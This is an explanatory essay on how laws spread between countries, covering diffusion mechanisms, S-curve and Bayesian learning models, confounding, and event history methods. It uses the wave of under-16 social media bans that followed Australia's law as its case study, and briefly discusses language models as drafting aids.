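# Policy diffusion between countries and the effect of AI drafting tools on legislative copying

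## What policy diffusion means and how a law travels from one country to another

Governments in different countries often pass similar laws within a few years of one another, and sometimes within weeks in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Either they influence one another, or they respond independently to the same conditions, such as an ageing population, a recession or a new technology. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's policy choices change the chance or timing of another's.

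While a wave is under way, it is hard to tell whether countries are copying one another or responding separately to the same concerns. Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 took effect in December 2025. Less than a year later, Perrino (2026), in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, counted more than 60 countries formally exploring restrictions and seven with bans in force. Ministers abroad may have been following Australia, but parents in many countries were already worried about their children's phones, and in 2024 Jonathan Haidt, a professor at New York University, had proposed an under-16 ban in a best-selling book, *The Anxious Generation*, which legislators in any country could read. The timing is consistent with either explanation. The size of the wave also depends on what is counted. An AFP tally from July 2026, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing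 list of countries move to ban social media for children*, came to just over 20 countries, but it covered measures in force or proposed, so the gap between 20 and 60 doesn't show how far restrictions spread in the three months between the counts.

### Diffusion, convergence and transfer

In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) give the standard definition of policy diffusion, which occurs when one country's policy decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". The word "conditioned" is loose enough to cover a government that copies a law outright, one that brings forward a law it was going to pass anyway and, on a literal reading, one that looks abroad and decides against a similar law. The influence can work through coercion, competition, learning or emulation, and international organisations or private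 groups can carry it.

Simmons and her co-authors were writing about a wave of political and economic liberalization. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 to almost 60 per cent. Selling state-owned companies, an outlandish idea when Margaret Thatcher campaigned on it in 1979, became ordinary policy in rich and poor countries alike. The political scientists Frieden and Rogowski had offered an explanation that did not depend on governments influencing one another. They argued that cheaper transport and communication raised the cost of keeping any economy closed, which gave every government the same growing reason to open up. Simmons and colleagues accept that such shocks matter, but argue that each government still decides how to respond, and that other governments' decisions affect its choice. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that stands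 until evidence overturns it, is that governments decide independently. Anyone who claims diffusion therefore has to show that conditions at home cannot by themselves predict when governments adopt a policy.

Convergence differs from diffusion, though people often use the words interchangeably. Knill (2005), in *Cross-national policy convergence*, defines it as any increase in the similarity of a policy across a set of jurisdictions over time, whatever the cause. Convergence is a result, while diffusion is a process, and each can occur without the other. If ten countries with ageing populations all raise the pension age after looking only at their own finances, their policies converge without diffusion. Diffusion can also produce hardly any convergence, as when a government borrows a foreign scheme and rebuilds it until the two have little in common. Simmons and colleagues found that the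 variation between countries in privatisation, financial openness and democracy shrank over the period they studied, which establishes convergence but not whether the countries influenced one another.

Policy transfer is closer to diffusion. Most writers quote Dolowitz and Marsh's definition of it as the process by which people use knowledge about policies in one political system to develop policies in another. The main difference is that researchers who study transfer follow a single borrowing in detail, including who visited whom, what they took home and what they changed, while those who study diffusion look at the pattern of adoptions across many governments. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, regards the two as essentially the same phenomenon. That is true of most cases but perhaps not all, since a finance minister who cuts a tax rate because a neighbouring country has cut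 its own responds to the neighbour's choice without taking any idea from it.

Scholars still disagree about what counts as diffusion. *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion* (2005) reserves the word for processes of "uncoordinated interdependence", which seems to exclude laws that countries pass to meet a treaty they negotiated together. Others exclude anything a stronger power imposes. Gilardi agrees with them in principle, but discusses coercion because so much of the literature counts it as diffusion. Knill also notes that most diffusion research includes every channel of influence between countries.

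### Contagion, and where the comparison with disease fails

In the study of policy diffusion, contagion is the claim that a government adopted a policy, or adopted it sooner, because others had. Attributing Britain's plans for an under-16 ban to contagion means claiming that Britain would have acted later or not at all without the example of Australia or another adopter. A map showing that countries adopted bans one after another cannot establish this causal link.

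The word comes from medicine, and the comparison is accurate in one respect, since each new adopter gives the remaining governments another example to come across. It misleads in others, because a government, unlike a person exposed to measles, can turn down a foreign law. Perrino reports that Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or oppose a full social media ban. Governments also change the laws they adopt. Minimum ages, the services covered and the methods of checking age differ among the countries that have acted, and Brazil has required platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to those of their parents. Governments can later repeal a law, too. Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, mentions that the American states of Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia revoked their compulsory schooling laws.

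The comparison with contagion also hides the fact that exposure to a policy can make a government less likely to adopt it. In Australia, more than 80 per cent of children under 16 were still using social media accounts in the first months of the ban, according to government and academic research that Perrino cites. If a minister elsewhere reads this and drops a similar bill, that is still diffusion under the definition above, because Australia's choice has changed another government's.

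### The S-shaped curve

The share of governments that have adopted a policy often follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few governments adopt it early, many follow in quick succession, and then adoption slows as likely adopters run out. Researchers in other fields knew this pattern well before political scientists took it up. Sociologists had traced the spread of hybrid seed corn among Iowa farmers and of new drugs among doctors, and in 1962 Everett Rogers brought such work together in *Diffusion of Innovations*.

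According to Boehmke and Skinner (2012), political science research on policy diffusion started from Rogers's book. In *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, Walker (1969) collected the dates on which state legislatures had adopted 88 programmes, from highway departments to the licensing of beauticians. He scored each state by how soon it had followed the first adopter, and New York ranked first and Mississippi last. Four years later, Gray fitted the S-curve to twelve state laws on education, welfare and civil rights.

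Gray's model supposes that leaders from states with a law meet leaders from states without it, and that some of these meetings produce a new adoption:

ΔA = b × A × (L − A)

Here A is the share of states that have adopted by a given year, ΔA is the rise in that share by the next year, L is the largest share that could ever adopt, and b is the strength of the interaction. The curve gets its shape from the product of A and L − A, the share that could still adopt. For example, if b is 0.3 and L is 1, meaning every state could adopt, the share grows by 2.7 percentage points in a year when a tenth of the states have the law. It grows by 7.5 points when half have it, and by 2.7 points again when nine tenths do, because few states are left to adopt it. Simple epidemic models multiply the infected by the uninfected in the same way.

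The model fitted all twelve laws closely, explaining at least 94 per cent of the variation in each. It also allowed for states that would never adopt. For fair-housing laws, Gray estimated L, the share of states that would ever adopt, at 0.39, almost exactly the share that had already done so. But a simpler equation without the interaction did nearly as well, and adding the interaction improved the fit significantly for only six of the laws.

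Gray acknowledges that an S-curve can arise even if states don't influence one another. If many small, unrelated circumstances determine when each state acts, most adoption dates will fall near the average, with a few early and a few late, and the running total will form an S. Gray preferred the explanation from interaction because observers of state government knew that legislators took cues from other states. That is a good reason, but it doesn't come from the curve itself. The same caution applies to the S-curves that Simmons and colleagues found in the spread of markets and democracy. Gray's equation also has no term for repeal, so its share of adopters can never fall.

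### Five steps from one country's law to another's

A curve of adoption dates shows little of what happens inside a government. For a law to spread from one country to another, people in the second country have to notice it, decide they want it, have it drafted, pass it, and then adapt and apply it. The steps overlap, and a proposal can stall at any of them.

Whether officials notice a law elsewhere depends on whom they talk to. Walker counted five national associations of American state officials before 1900, about 31 by 1930 and at least 86 by 1966. These associations used conferences and newsletters to spread news of what other states were doing. Laws also spread faster over this period. Programmes that began to spread between 1870 and 1899 took an average of 52.3 years from first adoption to last, compared with 25.6 years for those that began between 1930 and 1966. Part of the drop arises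 because some of the newer programmes had not finished spreading, and nearly all the rest came from faster adoption by the slowest states. The first twenty adoptions took 22.9 years in the early period and 18.4 in the late one, so better communication, with help from federal grants, sped up the slow states far more than the early adopters.

Walker pictured officials with more reports than they could read, who coped by looking for a similar place that had already solved the problem. Missouri's teachers' association, for example, knew that neighbouring Illinois spent more on its schools, but preferred to compare Missouri with Arkansas, Oklahoma and Nebraska. Another state's law can also force a decision. Walter Edge, governor of New Jersey in the 1940s, wrote that he would have liked to study a proposed law against discrimination for longer, but that New York had passed one and delay would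 have looked like political calculation.

Legislative counsel, the lawyers whom a parliament or government employs to write and check bills, may then draft the text. Alternatively, an interest group may supply a model bill, a ready-made draft that it offers to many legislatures. Copying is most visible at this stage, chiefly because mistakes get copied too. In 1931 California passed a "fair trade" law, which let manufacturers fix the retail prices of their goods. Twenty states followed it word for word or nearly so, and ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors. Gilardi, drawing on work by Sharman, recounts that Venezuelan officials copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that the Venezuelan law invoked the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on the Mexican list.

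Most borrowed ideas seem to stall before they become law. Few of the 60 or more countries in Perrino's count have passed a law, and many of the bills in progress lack the support of a majority or of the ruling party. Foreign examples still help at this stage, since a legislator can answer predictions of disaster by pointing to a law that works in a neighboring country.

The last step, adapting and applying the law, determines what it does in practice. Gilardi borrows the political scientist Kurt Weyland's distinction between a principle, such as universal health coverage, and a model, such as the privatised pensions that Chile introduced in the 1980s. Governments tend to adopt a model with few changes, while reforms based on a principle differ widely from place to place. Even a closely copied law can fail in practice. Oklahoma followed other states in creating a civil rights commission but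 gave it $2,500. Malaysia's social media ban, due in June 2026, was postponed to January 2027 after companies declined to carry out the identity checks it required.

Researchers have much better records of the fourth step, adoption, than of the others. Legislatures publish the dates they pass laws, but, as Gray remarked of the American states, nobody knows when officials first heard of the idea. A change that shortened only the noticing or the drafting would therefore show up in adoption data indirectly, if at all.

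### What a language model does with legal text

Much of the work in these steps is reading and writing, which language models can help with. A language model is an AI system that produces and analyses text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions. An official can give the model a foreign statute and ask for a translation, a summary, a list of differences from domestic law, or a similar bill in the local drafting style.

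A model that is given the statute, or a search tool that can fetch it, can stay close to the actual text, though it may still misread it. Without either, it relies on patterns from its training. It may then reproduce the wording of an existing law without naming the source, or cite a section that does not exist as fluently as it would cite a real one.

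## The four ways one government's choice affects another's

A government may copy a foreign law because a stronger power insists on it, because it fears losing business to countries that have the law, because the law seems to have worked, or because governments it respects have passed it. Political scientists call these mechanisms coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They lead to different expectations about how fast a law spreads, who copies whom and how much the wording changes. Researchers have studied speed and direction far more than wording, so the expectations about wording are mostly inferred from governments' motives.

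### Coercion

Coercion occurs when a powerful state or an international organisation pressures another government to change a policy, usually by attaching a condition to something that government needs, such as a loan or membership. Simmons and colleagues also include softer forms, in which a large country's decision leaves smaller ones little choice. They cite Mexico, which opened its economy after the United States and Canada created a free trade area.

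The European Union's eastward enlargement is the classic case. The EU required candidate countries to adopt its existing body of law and to meet political conditions such as respect for minorities. In a study that Gilardi reviews, Mattli and Plümper estimated that the prospect of joining explained about 40 per cent of the variation in the quality of regulation among countries moving from communism to a market economy. That figure may overstate the EU's influence, because countries that already regulated well probably had better prospects of joining. The conditions became less effective after the 2004 enlargement. In countries with ethnic conflicts, such as Serbia and Turkey, governments found the EU's demands on minority rights too politically damaging at home to meet.

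The evidence that loans influence policy is weaker. Brooks found no relationship between World Bank lending and pension reform in Latin America, the former communist countries or rich OECD countries. Weyland's interviews and documents from Latin America also show that even governments that depended on aid departed from the Bank's advice on important points. But lenders concentrate on the most reluctant governments, which makes their influence look smaller than it is. Some governments also welcome loan conditions because they can blame a foreign lender for a reform they wanted anyway, in which case there is little real coercion.

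If coercion is at work, laws should spread from strong to weak, and several weak countries may adopt the same law without paying attention to one another. Adoption should follow the stronger party's timetable and speed up when the reward is close and credible. The wording should stay close to the required template because an outside body checks it, so any adaptation is more likely to happen in enforcement, which is harder for outsiders to see.

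### Competition

Competition can spread policies without a dominant power. Governments watch the countries they compete with for investment or export markets, and respond when a rival's policy change threatens to draw business away. Simmons and colleagues describe how this can upset a stable arrangement. Many governments would like to tax and regulate heavily, and they can do so safely while their rivals do the same. Once one loosens its rules, the others risk losing jobs unless they follow. The new policy doesn't have to work, as long as investors believe it does.

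Elkins, Guzman and Simmons tested whether competition between countries helps spread bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise legal protection to each other's investors. For each country, they calculated how many of its competitors had already signed one, giving more weight to closer competitors. They measured closeness in three ways: whether two countries exported to the same markets, exported the same goods, and had similar levels of education and infrastructure. On all three measures, countries were more likely to sign when close competitors had signed. In Gilardi's illustration, a country that sells coffee to Europe responds to treaties signed by other countries that sell coffee to Europe, but not to those signed by countries that sell steel to North America.

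The same study found some evidence of other mechanisms. Countries that drew on International Monetary Fund (IMF) resources signed more often, which may reflect pressure. Signings also rose in years when treaties were associated with larger investment inflows, which is consistent with learning. Region, shared language and colonial history made no difference, which is evidence against emulation.

Competition sometimes pushes standards up, and it doesn't always push them down. Tax studies have found no general race to the bottom, because domestic politics limits how far governments will cut taxes. After California tightened its car emission rules in the 1970s, manufacturers had to meet them to keep selling there. Companies that have paid to meet a strict rule have a reason to want the same rule at home. Similarly, Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash found that labour rights tend to be stronger in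 countries that trade heavily with partners that protect them. The effect was larger on labour laws than on workplace practice.

Competition should lead countries with similar economies to copy one another, and to do so quickly when a policy soon affects trade or investment. The wording matters only where investors compare it. A government competing on tax may want a rate slightly below its rival's, so a policy can spread without its exact terms being copied.

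### Learning

A government may adopt a policy because of its results elsewhere. Ministers or their advisers see what the policy did in other countries, revise their view of what it would do at home, and adopt it if the revised view is good enough. Gilardi, Füglister and Luyet studied this in reforms to how OECD countries pay for hospitals. At each point in time, they estimated whether the reform had been associated with lower spending in the countries that already had it. Governments were more likely to reform when it had. The reform need not have caused the lower spending, since a misleading correlation can also persuade officials. The finding is strong evidence that adoption followed apparent success, but it doesn't show that officials consulted the figures.

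Economists describe this kind of learning with Bayes' rule, which gives the weight that new evidence should carry against an existing belief. Suppose a health ministry has a guess, m₀, at how much a hospital reform would save per resident each year. It holds the guess with strength k, counted in countries, so that k = 4 means it trusts its guess as much as it would trust results from four countries. It then sees results from n countries, which average x. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the new estimate is:

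m = (k × m₀ + n × x) / (k + n)

The government adopts the reform once m is greater than c, the yearly cost per resident.

Suppose a reform costs €50 and a ministry initially guesses that it will save €20, with a strength of 4. Each country that has tried the reform saves €80. The first result raises the ministry's estimate to €32, the second to €40, the third to about €46 and the fourth to €50. The ministry adopts the reform after the fifth result, which raises the estimate to about €53. A more stubborn ministry, with a strength of 12, would adopt it only after the thirteenth result. If the original ministry gave the results half weight because it considered the other countries so different from its own, it would need nine.

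Poor results abroad also change the estimate. If the third country had saved only €10, the estimate would have dropped from €40 to about €36. If the average saving abroad were below €50, this ministry would not adopt the reform, however many other countries did.

In the model, adoption can also spread in a wave. Suppose two countries have saved €80 each, and the remaining governments differ only in how firmly they hold their initial guess, with k equal to 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two results are enough to persuade the government with a k of 1 to adopt the reform. Its own result makes three, which is enough for the next government, and so on through the group. But each government has to wait for the previous one's results, so a wave driven only by learning can't move faster than the evidence comes in.

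Meseguer tested Bayesian learning by calculating what governments should have believed about privatisation and other market policies, given economic growth at home, in their region and around the world. These beliefs helped to predict adoption, though not consistently for every policy. Governments also take shortcuts. After Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, its savings rate rose sharply. Governments elsewhere in Latin America treated the rise as proof of success, and many introduced similar reforms. Weyland found that other factors had caused most of the increase. In Bayesian terms, those governments gave one vivid result far too much weight and overestimated the reform's benefit.

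Politicians also learn how policies affect elections. Gilardi found that when rich countries cut unemployment benefits, right-wing governments paid more attention to how earlier cuts had affected the re-election chances of the governments that made them, while left-wing governments paid more attention to the economic effects. A politician can therefore learn from a policy that produced no measurable benefit if the government that introduced it stayed in office.

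When governments learn from each other, laws should spread from places where they worked to places with similar problems. The spread should start slowly, because results take time to appear. A government that knows which part of a law produced the benefit can rewrite the rest to suit its own institutions, but one that doesn't know has good reason to copy the whole text to avoid leaving out the part that mattered.

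### Voters who look abroad

Most accounts of learning are about officials and experts. The legal scholar Katerina Linos, in *The Democratic Foundations of Policy Diffusion* (2013), argues that voters use foreign examples too. Few people can judge a proposal for parental leave or health insurance on its details, and they may suspect the politician proposing it of being extreme or incompetent. Hearing that other countries already have the policy, or that an international organisation recommends it, gives them some reassurance from outside domestic politics. Politicians therefore have an electoral reason to borrow policies and to say openly that they are doing so.

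In Linos's survey experiments, Americans' views on family policy shifted substantially when she told them what other countries did or what the United Nations recommended, even though one might expect foreign examples to count for little in the United States. In her data on rich democracies, governments disproportionately followed countries that appeared in the news their citizens read. So a small country with excellent results may have fewer imitators than a large neighbour with mediocre ones. The experiments establish that foreign examples can move opinion, but the link from opinion to legislation is less certain, because countries that follow each other's news also tend to trade with each other, share a language and face similar problems.

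Switzerland's smoking bans illustrate this well. Italy had banned smoking in bars and restaurants with little trouble, which surprised many people because it had a reputation for lax enforcement. In 2008 a leading Swiss newspaper wrote that Switzerland should easily be able to do the same.

### Emulation

In emulation, the second government cares about being seen to have the right policy and pays little attention to whether it works. It may want recognition as a modern state, or it may follow countries it regards as peers because they share its language, religion or history. International organisations and expert networks help define what counts as the right policy.

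The best evidence comes from policies that governments adopt but cannot carry out. Strang and Chang found that many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues point out that a poor country may sincerely accept a standard it cannot afford to meet. Similarly, every country expanded mass schooling between 1950 and 1970, whatever its ideology or income level.

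Emulation can speed up sharply. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm reaches a tipping point when about a third of the potential adopters have accepted it. After that, the burden of justification shifts from the policy's supporters to its opponents. By 2006 international observers monitored more than 80 per cent of elections in countries that were not yet established democracies. Hyde explains this figure differently, arguing that once honest governments invite observers, dishonest ones do too because refusing looks like an admission of cheating. This explanation depends more on concern for aid and reputation than on belief in a norm, though the adoption curve would look much the same.

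One would expect emulators to copy prestigious or culturally close countries, and to adopt a policy faster as more countries adopt it, even without new evidence about its results. One would also expect them to copy a law's title and visible features faithfully, but to put less effort into the budgets and agencies needed to make it work.

### Minimum ages for social media after Australia's 2024 Act

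Laws that set a minimum age for social media show how hard it is to tell these mechanisms apart. Australia passed its law in late 2024, and the ban took effect about a year later. *Mapping the spread of child safety rules* (2026), a survey by the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), covers later bans in other countries. Indonesia began barring under-16s from platforms it considers high-risk in March 2026. Turkey's parliament passed a ban for under-15s in April, and the United Arab Emirates approved one in June. Gabon also introduced an under-16 ban that year. Greece enacted its ban for under-15s in October (Dent, 2026, *Greece enacts social media ban for kids under 15*).

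Other governments had reached different stages and gave different reasons. In the table, Britain's reasons come from the Associated Press's *Britain is banning children from using social media* (2026), France's from The Jerusalem Post, and the rest from CEPA.

| Country | Position in 2026 | Stated reason or influence |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Government introduced an under-16 bill in August | Inquiry into online harm to young people; an earlier, failed bill followed Australia's |
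| Britain | Government plans an under-16 ban for early 2027 | Harmful content and excessive screen time |
| France | Parliament passed an under-15 ban in July; the Constitutional Council ruled against it in August | Online bullying and mental health |
| Switzerland | Officials began considering a ban after Australia's took effect | A federal youth commission objects that a ban could breach children's right to information |
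| Ireland | No national ban | Government policy is to follow the EU's position |
| Italy | Government declined to propose a ban | Teenagers can easily get round one |
| Estonia | Government opposes EU restrictions | Young people belong in the information society |

Governments that decided early could have learned little from how Australia's ban affected children. Duball's *Children's social media bans* reported that Australia's online safety regulator was only beginning a multi-year evaluation after the law took effect. Early news was that most under-16s were still using social media, and the regulator's head, Julie Inman Grant, conceded that harm had not yet fallen. Britain and Greece went ahead anyway, so under the learning model they must have started with a high estimate of the benefit or given the Australian results little weight. They could, however, have learned that a ban was feasible,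 since companies had closed more than 4.5 million accounts and Australia's government had shown that a parliament would pass such a law. Italy's refusal looks more like learning, though its prime minister could have reached the same view by watching Italian teenagers.

There are signs of emulation as well. In October 2025, before any results existed, every EU member except Belgium and Estonia signed a declaration in favour of a "digital age of majority". Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called the countries planning bans a new "coalition of the willing". The Irish Times' *What steps have other countries taken to protect children online?* (2026) urged Irish legislators to look beyond the English-speaking world, which suggests they were looking mainly within it. But leaders who respond separately to the same worry may also join together to share the political risk.

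Competition seems the least likely explanation, because a country is unlikely to lose investment for lack of an age limit. Still, companies that have built age checks for one market have less reason to resist them in another. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed in a US legal settlement to introduce age checks, then urged YouTube and TikTok to make similar changes. Carmakers that had paid to meet California's standards had the same reason to want their rivals held to them.

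Coercion, or something like it, may come later in Europe. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed an EU KIDS Act, with a ban for under-13s and supervised accounts from 13 to 15. If the EU adopts it, the rules will apply in Estonia too, but Estonia would have had a vote on them, unlike a country facing an IMF condition.

Governments may also have acted because their own voters wanted a ban. Khaleej Times' *From Australia to Europe, countries move to curb children's social media access* cites an Ipsos poll, published in August 2025, in which 82 per cent of Spaniards wanted a social media ban for under-14s, up from 73 per cent in 2024. The increase came before Australia's ban took effect and could reflect worry at home, news of the Australian law, or both. Linos's argument applies only to the part of the increase caused by influence from abroad.

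New Zealand's case shows how hard it is to tell the mechanisms apart. Its first bill followed Australia's text, so Australia almost certainly influenced it. But Australia is its neighbour, shares its language and fills much of its foreign news, so voters, officials and a government seeking to emulate others would all have looked there. A copied text can show which law a government borrowed without showing why. Statistical comparison across many countries can help, but only if researchers can measure each mechanism separately.

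### A patchy set of categories

Researchers often can't tell the four mechanisms apart. Maggetti and Gilardi (2015), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, reviewed 114 articles and found that researchers used the same indicator for different mechanisms and different indicators for the same one. Geographic closeness is the most ambiguous indicator, since neighbours trade, talk and resemble each other. The number of previous adopters is nearly as ambiguous. Brooks used the share of a region that had privatised pensions to measure learning, while other researchers use similar counts to measure emulation.

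Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, trace the confusion to the categories, which they call a "patchy set". Researchers took the four mechanisms from different fields, and some cover more than one process. Learning, for instance, can mean that one government calculates from data or that a network of experts agrees on what counts as knowledge. Competition combines a cause with one response to it. Governments whose policies affect each other may compete, but they can also agree on a common standard. Blatter and colleagues also consider the set lopsided, because three of the mechanisms assume governments that calculate consequences, with only emulation giving the main role to shared ideas, and because only coercion allows for governments of unequal standing.

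Their replacement is based on whether governments calculate or are guided by shared ideas, and whether the governments or policies involved are on an equal footing. These two distinctions give four motives, each with one pathway within a single policy field and another that crosses fields.

| Motive | Within one policy field | Across policy fields |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | A ministry with a new problem collects information on other countries' solutions | Another country's policy undermines one's own, for example by drawing investors away |
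| Rights and duties | A higher court or authority requires compliance with a common rule | A state changes its policies to gain membership of an organisation |
| Ideology | Campaigners with the same view of a problem work across borders | Parties of the same political family share ideas and act on them in office |
| Recognition | Experts identify a best practice, and governments adopt it to look responsible | Public attention surges, and governments seize on a ready-made solution to look responsive |

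The new categories sharpen the questions about social media. The party pathway, which requires a change of government that brings a different political family to power, fits badly because Labour in Britain and a conservative government in Greece both backed bans. A sudden surge of public attention fits better. An age limit is easy to explain, it came with a working example, and campaigners were already promoting it before Australia acted. Under the older scheme, a researcher could have filed the same facts under learning or emulation.

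But the typology covers only liberal democracies, as Blatter and colleagues state. It excludes Gabon, which suspended all social media from February to April 2026 during anti-government protests, and several other countries with age limits. An age check that identifies every user may appeal to such governments for reasons unrelated to children. Blatter and colleagues suggest that alliances between similar regimes could replace party families in these cases, but they do not develop that version.

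Other scholars would revise the old categories. Before Blatter and colleagues wrote, Maggetti and Gilardi had proposed keeping learning, competition and emulation, each with a suitable measure, and dropping coercion because it involves a central actor. A study of learning, for example, would need information on whether the policy succeeded. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2019), in *The politics of policy diffusion*, keep all four mechanisms but accept that the usual model leaves politics in the background. Sybille Münch, in work summarised by *Policy & Politics*, doubts that researchers should look for one dominant mechanism and prefers to trace how the people involved interpret a policy at each step.

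Münch's approach suits the study of a single law better than a comparison of a hundred countries. Researchers making large comparisons must choose between the two sets of categories, and clearer definitions solve only part of the problem. If a minister wants to protect children, please voters and align with Australia, researchers can't tell from the date the law passed which motive mattered most.

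## How researchers tell influence from governments acting alike

Gray acknowledged that an S-curve does not prove influence. A map on which a law seems to spread from neighbour to neighbour does not prove it either, because countries that pay no attention to one another can produce both patterns.

Imagine ten countries, A to J, in a row along a coast. Each scores its own water shortage and, in the year its score reaches 100, passes a law limiting groundwater use. At the start, the shortage is worst in E and milder towards both ends. A drying climate then adds five points a year to every score. No government knows what any other has done.

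| Country | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 55 | 65 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 45 |
| Year it passes the law | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

Two countries have the law after four years, eight after eight years and all ten after eleven, which is roughly an S-curve. The law starts in E and moves outwards in both directions, and every later adopter borders a country that already has it. Suppose a researcher checks, for each year after E's law and each country still without one, whether a neighbour had acted by the year before. Countries with such a neighbour passed the law in 9 of 16 yearly observations, and countries without one passed it in none of 29. These results look like overwhelming evidence of contagion, even though the other nine countries would have passed their laws in exactly the same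 years if E had never acted.

A researcher who had the shortage scores would see the mistake, because every country acted only when its score reached 100. Real researchers rarely have such a score. They often don't know which problem led a government to act or how bad it had to get first, and the threshold probably differs between governments.

The British statistician Francis Galton raised this difficulty in 1889, when he commented on a paper that compared marriage customs across many societies. He asked how far the customs were independent, since some tribes might have taken them from a common source. Gilardi notes that researchers still call this "Galton's problem", and that until recently most treated it as a nuisance to remove from their data, while diffusion researchers want to measure it.

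### Shocks, similarity and two-way influence

The coast has two confounders, factors that link governments' choices without one choice causing another. One is the drying climate, a common shock, meaning an event that hits many governments at once and can make them act alike. The other is that neighbours started out with similar shortages. Statisticians who study friendships call the equivalent pattern homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes both confounders as nearly ubiquitous in social networks, because friends resemble each other to begin with and then share the same surroundings. Countries don't choose their neighbours, but neighbours tend to share a climate and a history. Countries do choose their allies and trading partners, often because of their similarities.

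Two-way influence causes a different problem. Suppose two neighbouring countries each tax fuel at 20 cents a litre. Each may ignore the other and want a tax of 20. Or each may want 10 on its own but add half of its neighbour's rate, which also leaves both at 20, since 10 plus half of 20 is 20. The rates are the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from them whether the influence is zero or a half. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, because the average behaviour of a group partly reflects the behaviour of each member. He showed in 1993 that researchers generally cannot work out how much a group's average affects its members without strong assumptions about the form of the relationship, and sometimes not even with them. Knowing who moved first helps, but governments discuss their plans before they legislate, so the first to pass a law may have got the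 idea from the second.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that data on particular ties, such as who is friends with whom, do not supply what group averages lack when similarity has unrecorded causes. Their argument is about people, but it also applies to governments. Suppose that an unrecorded trait, such as trust in expert advice, affects both which countries a government works with and which laws it passes. A law passed by one partner is then evidence about that partner's trait and, because the two governments are partners, about the other government's trait and the law it will pass next. The first government's choice therefore predicts the second's whether or not there was any influence between them.

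More data on the two governments' past choices, or data on a third government, does not remove the problem. Researchers can solve it by recording every part of the trait that affects behaviour, or every part that affects who forms ties with whom. They have to judge from their knowledge of the subject whether they have done so, because no standard statistical test can settle it.

Shalizi and Thomas also simulated a test that other researchers were using at the time. When one person names another as a friend but isn't named back, influence should run mainly from the named friend to the namer, so a stronger correlation in that direction seemed to be good evidence of contagion. They created networks of 400 people in which a hidden trait drove everyone's behaviour and nobody influenced anybody. The correlation was still stronger in that direction in about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, compared with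 the roughly 50 per cent expected from a sound test.

Researchers can also mistake influence for the effect of a shared trait. In another simulation, people of two types mostly knew others of their own type. Each made an initial choice at random and then copied randomly chosen acquaintances. Eventually one type favoured one choice, although type had no effect on anyone's preferences, and later the association reversed. If rich countries mainly copy other rich countries, a law can likewise look like a consequence of wealth, and a researcher who adjusts for wealth will remove some of the real influence from the estimate.

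### Event history models

The most common statistical tool is event history analysis, which political scientists adapted from the study of survival times. It starts when the first government adopts a policy. In every later year the researcher looks only at governments that have not adopted it yet, known as the risk set, and estimates each one's chance of adopting that year. This chance is the hazard. One common version is:

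hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β × Nᵢ(t−1) + γ × Xᵢ(t))

Here hᵢ(t) is government i's hazard in year t, and h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which all governments share and can change over time. Nᵢ(t−1) measures earlier adoption by others, for example the proportion of neighbours that had the policy by the previous year, and Xᵢ(t) stands for domestic conditions such as income or the party in power. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which a variable multiplies the chance of adopting among governments that haven't yet adopted, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. If N is the proportion of neighbours that have adopted, and a government has a 3 per cent chance of adopting in a given year when none of them have, a hazard ratio of 2 would raise that chance to 6 per cent when all of them have.

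Berry and Berry introduced the method to the field in 1990 with a study of American state lotteries. Earlier work had usually tested either conditions inside a state or influences from outside it, but Berry and Berry put both into one equation. States were more likely to start a lottery when neighbours had one, when their finances were poor and when elections made it attractive.

A researcher who reads β as contagion must assume that X covers every domestic reason to adopt that neighbours share. A model of the coast without the shortage scores would produce an enormous hazard ratio, and the error would not be visible in its output. The basic version also assumes that every government will eventually adopt the policy. Cure models relax this assumption by estimating the chance that a government never adopts, though a prediction of "never" can prove wrong when politics changes.

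Results also depend on when the researcher's data end. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) took 83 policies that at least 42 American states eventually adopted. For each policy, they reran the same model, adding one year of adoptions each time. The estimated effect of neighbours swung widely until about 20 states had adopted, and it was statistically significant at any point for only 22 of the 83 policies. The effect held up for lotteries, but for tougher shoplifting penalties it was significant in one early run and then disappeared. Mallinson and Jansa left out the special variables that a study of each policy would include, so their results don't settle whether neighbours influenced any particular law. Anyone who models a wave of laws while it is under way, such as the social media bans, is working in the range where the estimates were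 least stable.

### Spatial lag models

Event history analysis suits policies that a government either has or lacks. For policies that vary by degree, such as a tax rate, researchers often use a spatial lag model:

yᵢ(t) = ρ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t−1) + γ × Xᵢ(t) + uᵢ + vₜ + eᵢ(t)

The policy of country i in year t, yᵢ(t), depends partly on a weighted average of other countries' policies the year before. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how closely country j is connected to country i, and each country's weights add up to 1. The number ρ measures how strongly that average influences country i's policy. The term uᵢ covers the country's lasting characteristics, vₜ covers whatever affects all countries equally in a given year, and eᵢ(t) is whatever the other terms don't explain.

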